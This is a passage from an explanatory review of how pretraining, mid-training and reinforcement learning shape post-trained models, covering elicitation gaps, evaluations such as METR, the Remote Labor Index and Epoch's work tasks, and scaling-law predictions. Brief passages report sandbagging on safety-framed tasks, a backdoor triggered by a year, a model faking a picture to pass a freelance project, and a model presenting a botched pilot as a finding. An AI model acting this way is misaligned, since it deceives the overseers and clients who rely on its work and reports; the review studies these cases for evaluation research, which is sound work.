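Whether a version could already produce a full solution predicted well whether it would improve. Nine of the 18 versions had solved at least one of the new problems within 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, and all nine improved. Of the nine that had solved none, eight stayed at zero. Ranking the first nine by their pass@64 before reinforcement learning gave the same order as ranking them by final accuracy, except for one swapped pair of neighbours. Ordinary accuracy before reinforcement learning did nearly as well, with two such swaps, so making many attempts was mainly useful for spotting versions that succeeded very rarely.

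The exception was the Gemma model that had learned F and G separately. It failed every test problem before reinforcement learning and scored 47.6% afterwards. Qu later found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Researchers should therefore measure how often a model solves the training problems before reinforcement learning, and not only how it does on a separate test.

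Primitive coverage alone was a poor predictor of gains from reinforcement learning. All three models that had learned F and G separately could do each almost perfectly, yet two of them gained nothing. The models that had seen G only inside 300 combined examples got at most about 1% right on G alone, but reinforcement learning improved their scores by 17 to 39 points. They could use G in complete solutions, so testing it separately missed a skill they had. Qu acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that coverage improves on predictions made from support alone.

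Knowing the separate steps did make later teaching more effective. After training on 100 examples that combined F and G, all three models that already knew both steps began to solve problems, and they improved further with reinforcement learning. The models that knew only F stayed at zero. Coverage may therefore be most useful when a model never succeeds, because it helps a developer decide whether to teach the steps or how to combine them. This decision will be harder in ordinary mathematics or programming, where a problem may have many solutions and no agreed list of steps.

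### Controlling what pretraining contains

Qu's models had already been pretrained on data Qu didn't control. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million weights from scratch on generated word problems, so they could control how many arithmetic operations each problem needed and whether it was about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, for example. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct.

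In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128 on new problems in that range. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, also raised pass@128 by up to 42% on problems longer than any in pretraining. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations was much less useful, because the base model almost never solved them.

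The researchers therefore recommend training on problems that a model usually fails on a single attempt but can solve when given many, and choosing new problems in the same way as the model improves. Like Yuan and colleagues, they think Yue and colleagues found no new abilities because pretraining had already covered the test problems well.

In another experiment, a model learned during pretraining to solve problems with up to 20 operations in one setting. Any problems it saw in a second setting were the simplest kind, with only two operations. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model didn't learn to apply its longer reasoning there. When it made up 1%, the model did, even on problems with 20 operations.

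One percent of 10 billion tokens is still 100 million tokens. Nobody knows whether a large model would need the same share or the same number of tokens. In a 10-trillion-token run, the same share would be 100 billion tokens, a thousand times as many.

Mid-training can fill such gaps before reinforcement learning starts. Zhang and colleagues split a fixed amount of compute between mid-training on solutions with 11 to 14 operations and reinforcement learning on problems of the same length. For new problems of that length, mostly mid-training with a little reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy on a single attempt. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, using most of the compute for reinforcement learning worked better, but combining the two still beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. Mid-training made early successes more common, and reinforcement learning extended them to longer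 problems.

### Skills that are hard to add later

Some gaps in a base model may be too large for a short post-training stage to fill. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in the same series, in which a model learned mathematics only from error-free solutions. Fine-tuning methods that change only a small part of the model failed to teach it to correct errors. Fine-tuning all the weights also failed unless it lasted about as long as pretraining.

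By contrast, Gandhi and colleagues' Llama model quickly learned to check its work and backtrack, probably because its pretraining data contained some examples of writers noticing and correcting their mistakes, while the other model's data contained none. The small amount of fine-tuning that can make a rare habit common may be far too little to create a new one.

Allen-Zhu's experiments show how slowly models can learn a basic skill from ordinary web text. He pretrained 64 models with 1.3 billion to 8 billion weights on 1 trillion to 2 trillion tokens and tested them before any post-training. One test gave the birth years of three people and stated that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. For example, if Ann was born in 1987 and Bob in the same year as Ann, the model had to give Bob's birth year without writing out any working.

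Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Only the 8-billion-weight Transformers, the standard type of language model, did clearly better, at about 50%, which is the score a model would get if it knew the answer a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise. Most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. The models had trouble connecting the two facts, but without the extra text they found a birth year stated directly in the prompt at least 99% of the time.

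Larger models with more training may well do better, and leading laboratories pretrain on many more tokens. A model that writes out its steps can also avoid the difficulty by first writing that Bob was born in the same year as Ann and then looking up Ann's year. Post-training could therefore improve the answers a great deal without improving the model's ability to connect facts without writing out the steps.

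Allen-Zhu recommends including simple reasoning examples from early in pretraining, so that the model can develop reasoning skills while it learns facts. This is plausible, but the 64 runs don't test it because they all used the same collection of web text.

### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

More pretraining normally gives a model more knowledge and practice, but it can also make the model easier to damage in fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B from different points in pretraining to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the versions with more pretraining were always better. Afterward, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set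 of science questions. Overall, the fine-tuned 3-trillion-token model was only about as good as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

The researchers saw no such decline in a 7-billion-weight model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the problem might still appear with longer training. Some widely used models are closer to OLMo-1B's ratio. Llama-3-8B, for instance, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight.

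To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models, with 15 million to 90 million weights, and added random noise to those weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Fine-tuning, which also changes the weights, had a similar effect. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than it becomes fragile, so more pretraining helps. Later, the extra fragility can outweigh the improvement.

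Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, describe this fragility with an approximation. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ, then

increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × ‖Δ‖<sup>2</sup> × κ,

where ‖Δ‖ is the size of the change and κ measures how sharply the loss curves upward in that direction. Doubling the change quadruples the damage, and doubling the curvature doubles it. We can picture the base model at the bottom of a valley whose height is the loss. A step of the same length leads much higher up the side of a narrow valley than of a wide one. The formula works only for small changes. Springer and colleagues found that larger ones can do considerably more damage than it predicts.

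*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes the narrower valley mainly to how pretraining ends. Towards the end of a run, developers usually reduce the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Fine-tuning did much more damage to versions of SmolLM3-3B saved after this reduction began than to earlier ones. Rofin and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the reduction was the cause. The number of tokens probably matters too, because Springer and colleagues reduced the rate to zero for all their small models and still found that longer pretraining made them more fragile.

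Developers can reduce how much a model forgets during fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues found that models forgot less when fine-tuned with a lower learning rate, even when they learned the fine-tuning examples equally well. Watts and colleagues instead changed pretraining, using a method that steers the model towards weights where small changes keep the loss low. After they fine-tuned a model with 60 million weights on computer code, its pretraining loss rose by about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a conventionally trained model. Using the method only for a 50-billion-token mid-training stage reduced forgetting in OLMo-2-1B by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics.

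All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether longer pretraining also makes reinforcement learning less effective.

### A better base model

Watts and colleagues' method often left the base model with a similar or slightly higher loss, but the model was better after fine-tuning. Suppose a conventional model starts at a loss of 3.40 and a more robust one at 3.45. If fine-tuning raises those losses by 0.5 and 0.1, as it did in their experiment, they end at 3.90 and 3.55. A developer who compared the losses only before fine-tuning would choose the conventional model, even though it ends up worse.

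A model can also have low loss and still lack a skill. Among Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter models, a group of non-Transformers had lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than the standard Transformer. But with 2,000 tokens of unrelated text in the prompt, the best of that group found a stated birth year only 68% of the time, compared with more than 97% for the Transformers.

An important skill can have almost no effect on a model's average loss over all text. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on noticing a mistake, and a model raises the probability it gives to each of those tokens from 1% to 50%. Its average loss falls by only ln(50) ÷ 10,000, or about 0.0004. That improvement would be easy to miss on a loss curve, but it could give reinforcement learning a behavior to strengthen.

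Kang and colleagues (2025), cited by Qu, found that accuracy before reinforcement learning can be misleading too. In their experiments, models that scored higher after supervised fine-tuning could perform worse after reinforcement learning, and pass@*k* at high *k* was a better predictor of that later performance.

The better base model for a particular kind of post-training is the one that will be stronger afterward. It needs to solve some of the training problems within the number of attempts the developer can run, or have enough of the component skills that a short mid-training stage would let it do so. It also has to keep its other abilities as its weights change. Developers can test for all of this before committing to a long training run by sampling many answers to the training problems, testing steps separately and trying a short fine-tuning run. The better base model may differ between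 tasks, so a model with a lower loss can be the better start for a chatbot but the worse one for a system that has to find its own mistakes.

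## Why elicitation may decide performance on unfamiliar and real-world tasks

Developers can check how often a base model solves the problems they plan to train it on, but they can't do that for most of what people will later ask the model to do. Somebody will want help with a village choir's accounts or a lifeboat station's duty rota, and no developer is likely to have collected examples of either. On such tasks, a model's success may depend mainly on whether post-training taught it to use its general abilities wherever they help.

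### From a finite training set to an unfamiliar job

A large laboratory may build thousands of reinforcement learning environments (simulated jobs that are graded automatically) for post-training and still leave out most of the combinations of files, software and workplace rules found in real work. When a job resembles nothing in post-training, the model has to work out an approach from more general abilities. It gained most of these in pretraining, because pretraining text covers far more subjects than any collection of training tasks. Two models with the same abilities could therefore perform very differently on unfamiliar jobs if one learned in post-training to use those abilities broadly and the other learned to use them only in familiar settings.

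Suppose a job needs four abilities, and each of two models carries out each one correctly 95% of the time when it uses it. Let *u* be the chance that a model uses an ability without being told to. If the four are independent, then

chance of success = (0.95 × *u*)<sup>4</sup>.

| Situation | Chance of using each ability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar job, either model | 98% | 75% |
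| Unfamiliar job, model that uses its abilities broadly | 90% | 53% |
| Unfamiliar job, model that uses them narrowly | 60% | 11% |
| Any job, with a reminder at every step | 100% | 81% |

These invented models tie on a benchmark of familiar jobs. On the unfamiliar job, the narrow model has an elicitation gap of about 70 points, which is the difference between its score and the score it would get if its abilities were fully drawn out. But it would get the same 11% if it used all four abilities every time and got each one right only 57% of the time. So we can't tell from the score alone whether a model failed to use its abilities or lacked them.

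### An unusual set of accounts

The choir's treasurer hands over scanned receipts, a bank statement, and a notebook that groups payments by concert, without dates. The year-end balance is £4,310 in the notebook and £4,490 on the bank statement.

The missing £180 comes from a printing bill for £240 that the treasurer wrote down as £420. Bookkeepers look for swapped digits when a difference is divisible by nine, because swapping neighbouring digits *a* and *b* changes a number by (10*a* + *b*) − (10*b* + *a*) = 9(*a* − *b*), or by ten times that if the digits are hundreds and tens. The notebook also lists a £180 cheque for the hire of a hall, which would explain the difference if nobody had cashed it, but the bank statement shows that the hall cashed it in May. A model that accepts the cheque as the explanation will produce accounts that look tidy but are wrong.

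| Ability | Where the job needs it | How to test it separately |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Tickets sold in December for a March concert belong in next year's accounts | Ask which year the ticket money belongs to |
| Planning | Matching the notebook to the bank statement before writing the accounts | Ask for a plan and nothing else |
| Checking | Looking for the cheque on the bank statement before blaming it | Show the model the wrong explanation and ask whether the statement supports it |
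| Tool use | Getting the figures out of the scans and into a spreadsheet | Give it one scan and ask for the total |

If the model gets the ticket question wrong, it lacks a piece of knowledge, and telling it to be careful won't help. If it passes all four tests and still blames the cheque, it had what it needed but either didn't use it or couldn't combine the parts. Combining can be a skill of its own, since two of the three models Qu trained on two separate operations never learned to use them together.

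In post-training, the model probably practised checking computer programs by running the tests that came with them, but the choir's accounts come with no tests. If the model learned from that practice to look for independent evidence of a result, it will look for the cheque on the bank statement, but if it only learned to run test commands, the practice won't help.

### Other explanations for success and failure

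Laboratories might instead teach skills one job at a time. A model could then do the choir's accounts well because its training included a lot of messy bookkeeping, but do the lifeboat rota badly because nobody thought to include rotas. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, describes an extreme version of this in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). AI becomes extremely good at everything people turn into a benchmark or training environment, but a gap between simulated and real work persists. Millidge thinks this is unlikely because he already sees reinforcement learning generalise in practice. But even if the scenario is only partly true, laboratories might cover enough trades that few paying customers ever bring them an unfamiliar job, and broad elicitation would then matter less.

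A model may also lack an ability. In the same discussion, John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, says models are held back wherever their judgment is weaker or they can't check themselves well enough. In either case, the model could lack the ability or have it but rarely use it.

The model may also fail for reasons unrelated to its skills. The choir's receipts might fill more text than the model can take in at once, so that it no longer has access to the record of the hall's cheque when it reads the May statement. Or the harness may have no program for reading scans. A person who couldn't see the receipts or take notes would fail too.

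### Tests that can separate the explanations

Each of these explanations suggests a change that should help. Researchers can make the changes one at a time and see which raise the score.

| Change | What a large gain suggests | What else could cause the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Put two or three finished sets of club accounts in the prompt | The model had the skills but didn't recognise that the job needed them | The examples contained a rule the model didn't know |
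| Fine-tune lightly on a few dozen jobs | The training drew out abilities the model already had | The training taught it bookkeeping |
| Improve the harness, with lasting notes and a good reader for scans | Memory or tools were the limit | The new harness does some of the planning or checking itself |
| Allow ten times as many reasoning tokens | The model needed more steps, or room to check | It had more chances to hit on the answer by luck |

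Light fine-tuning is the most informative of these if the training jobs come from other trades. Researchers could train a model to check its work while costing recipes and drawing up timetables, then give it the choir's accounts. Its work on the accounts should improve if post-training can teach broad use of an ability, and stay about the same if models learn skills job by job. Training a second copy on the same jobs without the checking would show how much of any gain came from general practice with office work. Gandhi and colleagues used this kind of control when they gave Llama examples with empty reasoning.

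Researchers also have to decide what to do with the failures that remain. In its guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, divides them into "spurious" and "real" failures. A spurious failure is one that a small fix would remove on nearly every task, such as an agent submitting its answer unchecked with plenty of its token budget left. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, has no obvious fix. METR also recognises trade-offs, where a correction helps on one task and hurts on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens before it finishes.

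METR advises evaluators to fix spurious failures or count those runs as successes, and to keep real failures in the score if they remain after an honest attempt to fix them. A spurious behavioural failure should recur in the same direction and be noticeable to an attentive person with no special training. Blaming the first plausible cheque would count as spurious if the model made the same kind of mistake on other jobs. Putting the ticket money in the wrong year would be a real failure.

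The category of real failures still includes both missing abilities and harness shortcomings that would take a lot of work to correct. METR calls its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. It suggests testing elicitation methods on a "password-locked" model, which developers have trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. The developers know the model has the ability, so they can check whether a method draws it out.

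### When fine-tuning fails to reveal an ability

Even after fine-tuning, a model may score badly on a task it could do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives several reasons. The simplest is that human demonstrations may not suit the model. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts. Agents trained to copy the experts might therefore lose a strategy that worked for them.

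Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it needs a grader that can recognise good work. A grader that judged the choir's accounts by their neatness would reward the version that blames the cheque, and more training would make that mistake more common. The model also has to try the good strategy sometimes, because training can't reward a strategy the model never tries.

The training examples may also omit the tasks on which the model underperforms. Suppose an evaluator trains a model on five of ten tasks, chosen at random, and tests it on the rest. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that it isn't among the training tasks. This is most worrying when the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In its post, Redwood Research doubted that models at the time could sandbag selectively. In *Covert underperformance on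 safety research tasks*, OpenAI (November 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research.

An evaluator can avoid missing an ability by training the model on the task being tested, but this training may teach the ability instead of revealing it. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when its prompt contains the year 2024. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to do this from examples, so success after training would be little evidence of what the model could do before.

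### What post-training added to GPT-4

METR (2024) also published an early measurement of how much post-training improves agents. It gave versions of GPT-4 195 tasks from 12 families, including repairing a faulty server, building a small web service and estimating quantities without internet access. As far as METR could tell, none of the tasks had appeared in the models' pretraining data, and METR had not used them to develop its agents.

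| Version of GPT-4 | Harness | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Simple, with an example of an agent at work in the prompt | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 release | Simple | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 release | More tools, and a second model that picks the best of eight possible actions | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training made about as much difference as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best harness. METR's own work on the harness, which included training the second model on 8,947 human ratings of actions, added a statistically insignificant 8 points. More tokens would not have helped much either, because performance had levelled off by the 500,000-token limit for each task.

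These results support the claim that a base model can perform far below its finished version on tasks that METR had held out, but they don't show that the base model already had the ability. OpenAI may have taught GPT-4 to use tools, and general practice with tools would help on most of the 195 tasks. The base model's 5% is also probably too low, since METR spent only a day or two on its prompt. METR also left out some task families on which an agent built on a later GPT-4 never succeeded, which would exaggerate differences between models of about that strength.

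A large elicitation gap may remain even though the harness gave only a small gain. METR had to fine-tune the models through OpenAI's public service, which allowed only supervised fine-tuning, and it expected substantial room for improvement to remain. Two popular open-source harnesses, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, performed noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model. A careless choice of harness could therefore lead evaluators to underestimate what a model can do.

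### Does training on one task help with another?

Post-training can help on unfamiliar jobs only if what a model learns on its training tasks carries over to different ones. The clearest evidence that this can happen comes from Yuan and colleagues' experiment, in which practice at combining string functions also made a model better at Countdown, but only if it already knew the basics of the game. We would expect this if training taught a general way of using skills and the knowledge of each game had to come from elsewhere. However, both tasks were small puzzles with checkable answers, so the model only had to apply what it learned to a fairly similar task.

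Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that their small models carried long reasoning over to a second setting only if pretraining had included enough simple problems from that setting. If large models behave similarly, post-training could extend an ability to an unfamiliar job only if pretraining had covered some of the basics. It probably has for a choir's accounts, since the web contains plenty of text about small charities' bookkeeping, but it might not have for a company's private system of stock codes.

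Supervised fine-tuning can transfer poorly even when it covers many subjects. In Raghavendra and colleagues' comparison, training on LIMA's varied conversations improved a model's grade-school mathematics far less than training on worked problems did. That result fits the view that models learn skills separately for each task.

For the strongest recent models, some of the best evidence on unfamiliar tasks comes from games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe tests on Slay the Spire, a widely discussed strategy game from nearly a decade ago, and on its 2026 sequel. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs at the original's hardest difficulty and 35% at the sequel's hardest difficulty, which is easier. Top human players win an estimated 85% and 95%, respectively. Astra evidently didn't depend on remembered advice about the original, but the games are similar enough that much of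 what a player knows about one helps with the other.

The tasks in ARC-AGI-3 are even less familiar. They are small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, says the model beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels. A model can hardly do that without general abilities that it applies in new settings. But we can't tell from this result whether those abilities came from pretraining or from reinforcement learning on other games. The model also reportedly used a special adapter to play, so the harness may account for part of the result.

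### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as redrawing an engagement ring with a different stone or animating an advertisement for a tree-care company. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The first five figures below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

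| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

In thirteen months, the number of projects on which the best agent matched the professional rose from 6 to 99. The projects are so varied that Anthropic is unlikely to have trained its models on something close to each of them, so broad use of general abilities probably explains some of the rise.

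The harness also changed between tests. For GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety provided a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and, where a job needed one, a powerful graphics processor. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. The researchers didn't rerun the older models with this setup, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the harness.

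One of the additions looks a lot like elicitation. The researchers found that agents were too optimistic about their own work and seldom examined it critically, so they added a critic. This separate agent opens the finished files, compares them with the client's brief and sends the work back until it approves them or the money runs out. Adding the critic improved the results. If the critic runs on the same model as the worker, the model could already detect at least some of the faults but needed something to prompt it to check. The harness provided that prompt, so it also deserves credit for the gain.

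Other failures on the RLI look more like missing abilities. Agents couldn't do some jobs that take a professional little time, such as transcribing music or testing a game that runs in real time. Neither a reminder to check nor a longer budget will help a model that can't follow the music. Across the index, projects that took people longer were no harder for the agents. If memory for long tasks were the main limit, the agents should have done worst on long projects.

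The RLI also shows how hard it would be to train for this work directly. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators on four older agents. But it passed far too many projects from newer agents: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, where people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, and a judge would have to open the 3D model to notice. Using such a judge as the reward in reinforcement learning would train models to produce more fakes like this.

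### Two models that tied on benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own employees' work. The October 2026 round had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. Mantell and Stewart write that each of six models received roughly the background a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each, meaning that their work met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. The work on every task would still have needed revision.

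In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the successors of both models. They roughly tied on Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, but on Epoch's work tasks Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. No model met the employee standard on any task.

The invented example of the broad and narrow models has the same pattern of a tie on benchmarks and a gap on real work. But this pattern could also appear if Anthropic had trained its model on more office work, if GPT-6.2 Astra lacked some ability that the benchmarks don't test, or if one model worked better in the workspace. Chance could also explain some of the gap. Suppose a model's score on a task varies between attempts with a standard deviation of 20 points. With one attempt at each of 11 tasks, the difference between two equally good models would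 have a standard deviation of 20 × √(2 ÷ 11), or about 8.5 points, so a gap of 17 points would be unusual but possible.

Individual mistakes are better evidence of the cause than averages are. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. GPT-6 Astra had almost certainly learned that a low limit cuts answers short, and would probably have given that explanation if asked why the answers were blank. The mistake looks like a failure to use knowledge the model already had, though the researchers would have needed to ask it to be sure.

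Fable 5.1's main failure in graphic design is harder to attribute to poor elicitation. It had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. Hong also found in November that models preferred their own output to better human work. If a model can't recognise the better of two finished pieces, it may lack design judgment, and examples or extra reasoning are unlikely to elicit it.

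METR's recent results are consistent with this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve quickly on work that a program can check. But METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such tasks because nobody can grade them automatically. The models may therefore have the necessary judgment but lack the training to use it, or they may never have acquired it. Researchers could start to find out with few resources by lightly fine-tuning the models on a few hundred arguments scored by experts.

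### Does the same model lead everywhere?

So far, which model leads depends on the field. If broad use of abilities were a general property of a model, the model with more of it should lead on many kinds of unfamiliar work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch's index for the two models that tied in October. Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra's 170 in mathematics was a record, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164.

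The ranking of their successors also changes from one test of professional work to another. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite poor results in software engineering. On Epoch's test, it had been 17 points behind Fable 5.2.

These reversals fit the view that laboratories train skills field by field. They are weaker evidence against broad elicitation than they seem, because Kan and colleagues chose these fields because advanced AI is worth most there, and laboratories have the most reason to build training environments for such fields. A fairer test would use jobs that no laboratory would pay to train for, such as the choir's accounts and the lifeboat station's rota. If the same models did best across a few dozen unrelated jobs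 of that kind, and their lead shrank when every model got the same demonstrations and reminders, broad elicitation would be the best explanation.

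## Predicting task performance from pretraining loss

Tests on real work can only measure a model that already exists. To estimate how good a model will be before training it, researchers usually predict its pretraining loss from the planned computing power, then predict its test scores from that loss. The loss prediction is often accurate, but the test score prediction is much less reliable.

### From compute to loss

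The best-known formula for the loss comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to over 16 billion weights, and fitted

*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*<sup>α</sup> + *B* ÷ *D*<sup>β</sup>,

where *L* is the pretraining loss, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can always know which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training. *A* and *B* set the size of these two terms, and α and β set how fast they shrink. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations (FLOPs), so on a fixed budget a larger model has to train on fewer tokens.

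Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model, the formula gives

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>)<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 ÷ (1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>)<sup>0.28</sup> = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used about as much compute as Chinchilla but had 280 billion weights and only 300 billion training tokens. Its size term is lower, at 0.052, but its data term is higher, at 0.251, so its predicted loss is higher, at 1.99. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

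Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the formula's constants were slightly wrong. They recovered 240 data points from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the formula again.

| | Published fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| *A* and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.35 |
| *B* and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.37 |
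| Predicted loss of Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Predicted loss with ten times the weights and tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the difference to two mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical run. Their fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up.

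The two fits predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, but their predictions differ by about twice as much for a model with 100 times the compute. The published fit predicts a loss for that model slightly below the corrected value of *E*, which no model should be able to beat. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise finds that the formula's predictions get worse as the compute gap between the fitted models and the predicted model grows.

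The advice to increase weights and tokens in equal proportion has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows why by deriving the best ratio of tokens to weights, which is proportional to *C*<sup>(α − β) ÷ (α + β)</sup>, where *C* is the compute. The exponent is close to zero because α and β are nearly equal, so with the corrected values, 100 times as much compute changes the best ratio by only about 11%.

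Each set of constants applies to one kind of text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to results on C4, a collection of web pages. Its constants give a loss of 2.02 for a model with Chinchilla's size and training.

Small experiments can also mislead if researchers don't tune them well. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 4 million to 34 million weights. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each size, they couldn't see any regular pattern in the losses. They needed 256 combinations to get an accurate fit. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings. About 8% of random combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million weights, compared with 28% at 134 million.

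Careful predictions can be very accurate. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis et al., 2024) predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion weights trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%, using experiments that took 300 times less compute.

### From loss to a test score

To turn a loss into a test score, researchers fit a second curve. Meta used this two-step method for its Llama 3 models, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes. Its researchers first predicted the model's loss on the correct answers to a test, then converted that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. For a test with four options per question, the curve might be

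accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 ÷ (1 + exp(10 × (ℓ − 1))),

where ℓ is the loss on the correct answers and 0.25 is the score from guessing. With these invented constants, the same drop in loss has very different effects depending on where it happens.

| Drop in loss on the correct answers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 to 1.40 | 25.5% | 26.3% | 0.8 |
| 1.05 to 0.95 | 53.3% | 71.7% | 18.4 |
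| 0.60 to 0.50 | 98.7% | 99.5% | 0.8 |

Someone who saw only the accuracy might think the model had made a sudden breakthrough in the middle, although its loss fell by the same amount each time. Errors in the predicted loss also have a larger effect there. An error of 0.02 throws off the predicted accuracy by nearly 4 points.

The rise is especially hard to predict from small models that are still close to guessing. On a test with 1,000 questions, luck typically moves such a model's score by about 1.4 percentage points. Scores of 25.5% and 26.3% are therefore almost no help in predicting where accuracy will start to climb.

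Meta reduced this problem by adding its older Llama 2 models when it fitted the accuracy curve. These had taken more compute than the models it used to predict the loss, which were trained with at most 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs. It then forecast its largest Llama 3 model's score on ARC Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions. That model used 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs, almost 4,000 times as many as the largest run behind the loss prediction, and the forecast was only slightly too low. The result is impressive, but it covers only one benchmark.

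Gadre and colleagues tested the approach on more tasks. They used a slightly different curve,

error rate = ε − *k* × exp(−γ*L*),

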